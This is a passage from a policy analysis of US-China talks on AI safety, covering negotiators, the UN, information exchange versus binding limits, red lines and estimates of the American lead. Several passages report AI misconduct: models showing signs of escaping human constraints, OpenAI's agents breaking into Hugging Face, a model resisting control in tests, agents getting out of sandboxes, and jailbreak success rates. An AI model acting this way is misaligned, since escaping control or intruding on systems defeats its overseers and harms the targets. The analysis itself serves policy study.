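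Trump's support for the dialogue is not fully dependable. After the May summit he told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard" to put them on "when we are competing with each other". When he agreed to the alert system in September, he again said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Given these doubts, he could let the dialogue continue for years without allowing it to restrict anything.

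The officials below Trump change often. David Sacks stepped down as White House AI adviser in March 2026, which is partly why Treasury Secretary Bessent became the administration's main voice on AI talks with China. If Bessent left, his successor might have no interest in the subject. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the next administration could drop the dialogue as easily as Trump's dropped Biden's.

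China's senior officials have generally changed less often than U.S. officials, but He Lifeng will be 72 when the Communist Party holds its next congress in 2027, past the usual retirement age for top leaders. Both governments could lose their lead negotiators within about two years. Asia Society recommends continuity of personnel, which probably means giving the work to lower-ranking career officials. These officials would be less able to make concessions but more likely to still be in their jobs when something goes wrong.

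### The United Nations and China's new organization

China wants global AI rules to come mainly from the United Nations. It argues that the rules should rest on broad agreement among countries rather than be written by a few powerful ones alone. It has also built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

Some American policymakers see the organization as China's answer to Pax Silica, Helberg's effort to secure supply chains for American AI data centers. They suspect it will spread Chinese technology and influence along with Chinese ideas about regulation. Chinese officials can make a similar complaint about the United States. In May, Bessent said he wanted to put American "best practices" and "values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world".

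This disagreement is unlikely to end the dialogue. China held the same position when it went to Geneva in 2024 and when it agreed to new talks in 2026, and the two governments don't need UN approval to set up a link for urgent warnings. They would have more difficulty writing safety standards for other countries to adopt. China would want to take those standards to the UN or to Shanghai, while the Trump administration has said that dialogue must not lead to global governance. Asia Society hopes the two-country talks will eventually provide a foundation for a global organization, which is close to what the White House has promised to prevent.

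## Should the two countries bargain over AI or only exchange information?

Most specialists in both countries want the AI Dialogue to start with an exchange of information about the dangers of advanced AI, but they disagree about whether it should ever become a negotiation. Some Americans oppose signing any agreement, others would bargain only after the United States had widened its lead, and several Chinese scholars want agreed red lines. Exchanging information is an easier start because neither government has to trust the other or give anything up. But it does little to reduce the competitive pressure on both countries to hurry, so it works better as a first step than as the whole plan.

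### Exchange without concessions

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for Brookings two months before the New York talks, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two countries should only exchange information. They propose that technical officials from both governments meet often to compare how they test AI models and reduce the risks. Neither government would have to do anything in return for action by the other.

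The officials would start with models that could help people hack or make weapons of mass destruction, and models whose mistakes could damage critical infrastructure. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. The two sides would discuss how to make open-weight models safer, but the United States would not press China to restrict them, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

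Their example is the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons. They think that Biden and Xi negotiated only when and how to announce it, and that neither government made its policy depend on the other's promise.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he expects each government to make its most important safety decisions at home, for its own reasons. Talks would help both sides learn better methods and judge how well the other understands a danger. American officials could not just believe a Chinese official who said his government was testing for some risk, but they could often tell from his answers to detailed questions whether anyone had thought hard about it. Sheehan also thinks the United States could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models.

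In the Foreign Affairs article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the two countries begin by sharing how they test AI models for dangers, but not what the tests find. In one kind of study, researchers with different levels of skill work in a secure laboratory, and the organizers measure whether an AI model helps them make a dangerous compound faster than published papers would. American and Chinese experts could discuss how to run such a study safely, including which harmless experiment could stand in for the dangerous one, but they would keep secret how they got the model to help.

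The United States would gain from safer Chinese models even if it received nothing in return. Knight and Singer cite US government tests in which a DeepSeek model gave harmful answers 94 percent of the time when testers used common methods of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. Anyone can download the DeepSeek model, including American criminals.

They also point to gene editing. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins, scientists around the world objected, and China later tightened its rules without demanding concessions. The example shows that outside criticism can influence Chinese policy, but editing babies' genes offered China far less advantage over the United States than advanced AI does.

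### Is exchange enough?

Exchanging information can teach companies how to test their models, but it cannot make them wait for the results before releasing them. In a May policy memo described by the news site Domino Theory, Anthropic argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time on safety, and both governments might hesitate to regulate. Anthropic was arguing for tighter chip controls, but the same reasoning supports a mutual limit, which would also ease that pressure.

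Some people therefore want much more than an exchange of information. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to discuss slowing AI development together. Kimmel describes a more ambitious proposal, Plan A, under which both countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. He thinks China might see such a deal as a disguised attempt to contain it, and notes that China has resisted the openness that arms control requires, even for older weapons.

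MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and release restrictions only after the two sides had gradually built some trust. That may take too long, because Asia Society expects the talks to need at least a year or two to make progress, and AI models could improve a great deal in that time. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly.

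His better argument is that without information, each government will assume the other is ignoring safety to win the race. But information will reassure them only if it shows that the other side takes safety seriously. If American experts learned that Chinese companies barely tested their models for loss of control, some officials in Washington would want to move even faster.

Exchanging information could also make later bargaining possible. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at a Brookings event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI. "The short answer is no," he said, according to China Daily, because the countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. Regular technical meetings could reduce both problems, even if the participants never discussed limits on AI.

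### Talk but sign nothing

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favors limited government, welcomed the talks before the May summit but warned against any binding agreement. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* argues that formal limits favor the side that cheats or leaves, especially when cheating is hard to detect. The paper cites Japan, which left the Washington Naval Treaty and built as it liked after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty's limits, and the Soviet Union, which stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly broke it.

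The naval treaty is a poor example of hidden cheating. Japan understated the weight of some cruisers, but battleships were hard to hide. Japan also left the treaty openly, giving notice in December 1934 and remaining bound until the end of 1936. The US Navy was small partly because Congress had not paid for all the cruisers, aircraft carriers and destroyers that the treaties allowed, and did not authorize the navy to build up to the limits until 1934. Once Japan was free to build, the United States used an escape clause in a later treaty to allow itself bigger battleships, and in 1940 Congress ordered an expansion that Japan could not match.

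The treaty supports a different objection, which R Street does not make. An equal cap on AI would require the United States to give up a chance to pull further ahead, as it did in 1922. That year it gave up most of the battleships and battlecruisers it was building, although it could afford to finish them and Japan would have struggled to keep up.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel because, in both biology and AI, outsiders find it hard to tell permitted research from banned research. But President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969, more than two years before countries signed the convention, partly because biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The treaty therefore did not require the United States to give up anything it still wanted.

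R Street also goes too far in claiming that the countries that complied "never saw the defection coming". In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The next year the United States publicly asked for an explanation, but it lacked a way to find out the truth. Defectors revealed the scale of the program only at the end of the Cold War.

The two treaties suggest that a country need not reject every promise that nobody can check. Such a promise is dangerous if it requires the country to give up something valuable or persuades it to lower its defenses. The country loses little by making one if it would have acted the same way anyway.

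Countries can also design some limits around what each side can detect. In August 1963, less than two months after agreeing to set up their hotline, Washington and Moscow signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, all of which they could detect from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

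### Pressure first, agreement later

Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council staff, wants an agreement eventually. But in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get technology. As long as China expects to catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating, it will not accept serious limits or abide by them.

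McGuire would pair a dialogue confined to safety with "maximum pressure". The United States would close the loopholes in its chip controls and try to extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own models in return for even modest limits on American ones. In his view, China would also be more likely to comply, because better American AI would help Washington detect cheating.

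Nuclear history gives reason to doubt this. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The superpowers first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Kimmel sees the same pattern in China, which appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind.

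McGuire also reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. An American campaign to double or triple its lead would seem to confirm that view. The campaign might frighten Chinese leaders into an agreement, but it might also lead them to speed up their own program or try to sabotage American companies.

Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, raised another objection in response to Anthropic's memo. He argued that technical talks on safety will become harder if Americans publicly blame Chinese progress on theft and loopholes.

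The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that the chip controls had failed and that the two countries should reach an AI safety agreement. According to Domino Theory, he thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for one. Sheehan rejects that trade because safety work takes sustained effort, and a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. The United States also could not take back the chips it had sold if China later abandoned its promises.

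### Red lines and Chinese proposals

Triolo proposes something between an information exchange and a treaty. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he thinks the dialogue could create a crisis mechanism in which the governments define red lines around AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander consider that more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase. By late September, however, the two governments had agreed to set up the incident channel, which could become part of such a mechanism. They have not announced any red lines.

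With red lines, each side would know in advance what the other would treat as serious, but a badly written one could make an accident worse. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, Chinese officials might feel they had to respond because the agent had crossed a red line. The rules would have to separate accidents from attacks, or at least require the governments to consult each other before responding.

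Several Chinese scholars want something similar. AI Safety in China reports that Sun Chenghao considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use. He would also extend their nuclear pledge to Britain, France and Russia.

Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable hacking with AI and a list of protected kinds of infrastructure. She would begin with criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, because the two governments' interests overlap most clearly there. Technical experts could then compare how they test models and handle malfunctions. She thinks children's safety and jobs may be the least sensitive topics, so discussing them could be a good way to show goodwill.

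She criticizes Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared dangers while treating China's progress in AI as a threat. She also criticizes Beijing for asking for serious technical talks without publishing an agenda, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the topics.

Cai Cuihong insists on reciprocity and would limit an exchange to high-risk subjects. She also wants global AI governance to stay open to other countries, and she worries that governments will use "AI security" to justify restricting ordinary research, cloud services and open-source models.

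Other Chinese commentators are warier of the subject. An article published by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that American talk of "existential risks" presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. A commentary in China-US Focus describes a common Chinese view that, when distrust is this deep, the risks of formal cooperation on sensitive technology outweigh the benefits. But it adds that AI is changing that balance, because systems that escape control could harm both countries, and it supports limited cooperation on specific risks.

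On November 16, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no country could manage such dangers alone.

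Qing Yuan's proposed first steps are much milder. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), Qiushi's web version of the essay's final part, argues that because broad agreement is unlikely soon, countries should begin with uncontroversial projects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. It also recommends working through the United Nations and China's new AI organization, and holding long-term talks on harder subjects such as autonomous weapons. Joint projects might build goodwill, but forecasting floods together would not teach experts how to contain an AI agent. The essay supports cooperation on loss of control in principle but offers Washington nothing specific to negotiate.

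### How large is the American lead?

The size of the American lead in AI affects how much each side could lose by talking or waiting. In May, Bessent told CNBC that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September, Trump put the lead at roughly a year (Mills, 2026, *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*). Ten days later, a Chinese overview of global AI described a gap that keeps narrowing (Zhou Li, 2026, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*).

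| Estimate | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, September 2026 | About a year | His own judgment |
| McGuire, before the May summit | Eight months | How far China is behind in AI |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Seven months, with a range of four to 14 | Scores on its capabilities index |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026, in China Daily | About 3 percent, down from about 9 percent in May | Benchmark scores |
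| British and American testers, July 2026 | Kimi K3 scored less than half the average of top US models | Building complete cyberattacks |
| Zhou, September 2026 | A Chinese model, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 | One test of reasoning about software flaws |

The last two results may both be right, because finding a flaw and building a working attack take different skills. None of these figures shows for certain how far ahead the best unreleased American models are.

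McGuire's plan depends on the United States being able to widen its lead. If China is only a few months behind and making more of its own chips, the United States may never gain an 18-month lead and would lose time waiting for one. If unreleased American models are much further ahead, American companies have more to protect in a technical exchange.

### Does Beijing fear losing control of AI?

Chinese officials and state publications now discuss loss of control openly. China's latest AI safety framework includes a warning that AI may start to accelerate its own development, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described. Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers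 on frontier AI safety also rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures cited in Jewish World Review.

However, Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and has not offered to slow its own companies. Chinese writers also use AI's dangers to criticize the United States. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong Yan, 2026), published on Qiushi's website, said that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. It cited the break-in as proof that America's market-led approach puts too little emphasis on safety.

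These positions are consistent if Chinese leaders mainly fear a mistake by an American company, as the Center for American Progress suggests. They would then see less reason to restrain their own companies. Better evidence of fear would be a sacrifice at home, such as stopping a leading Chinese company from publishing a model's weights because the model had resisted control in tests.

### Does technical exchange give away capabilities?

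Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that an AI channel with China would probably involve "intellectual property theft". In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials answered a similar concern by saying that talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Both could be true, since people who ask good technical questions also reveal what they know.

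Sheehan admits that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. He suggests that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. Comparing the two effects is sensible, but nobody can measure either one that precisely. A method that makes an AI agent follow instructions more reliably could prevent accidents and also make the agent more useful to an army.

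Singer would ask American developers to help decide what officials should withhold, while keeping in mind that the companies have their own interests. He would not share the prompts that get models to disclose sensitive data, or specialist biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. Knight and Singer would also exclude from the talks anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

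During the Cold War, American scientists told their Soviet counterparts about technology to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Such locks make warheads safer without making them more destructive. The closest equivalent for AI may be a secure test environment, or sandbox, which Sheehan suggested as a topic at the October event. American engineers could describe in general terms how an agent got out of a sandbox without explaining how they had trained the agent. Chinese companies could then fix similar weaknesses before one of their agents reached an American network.
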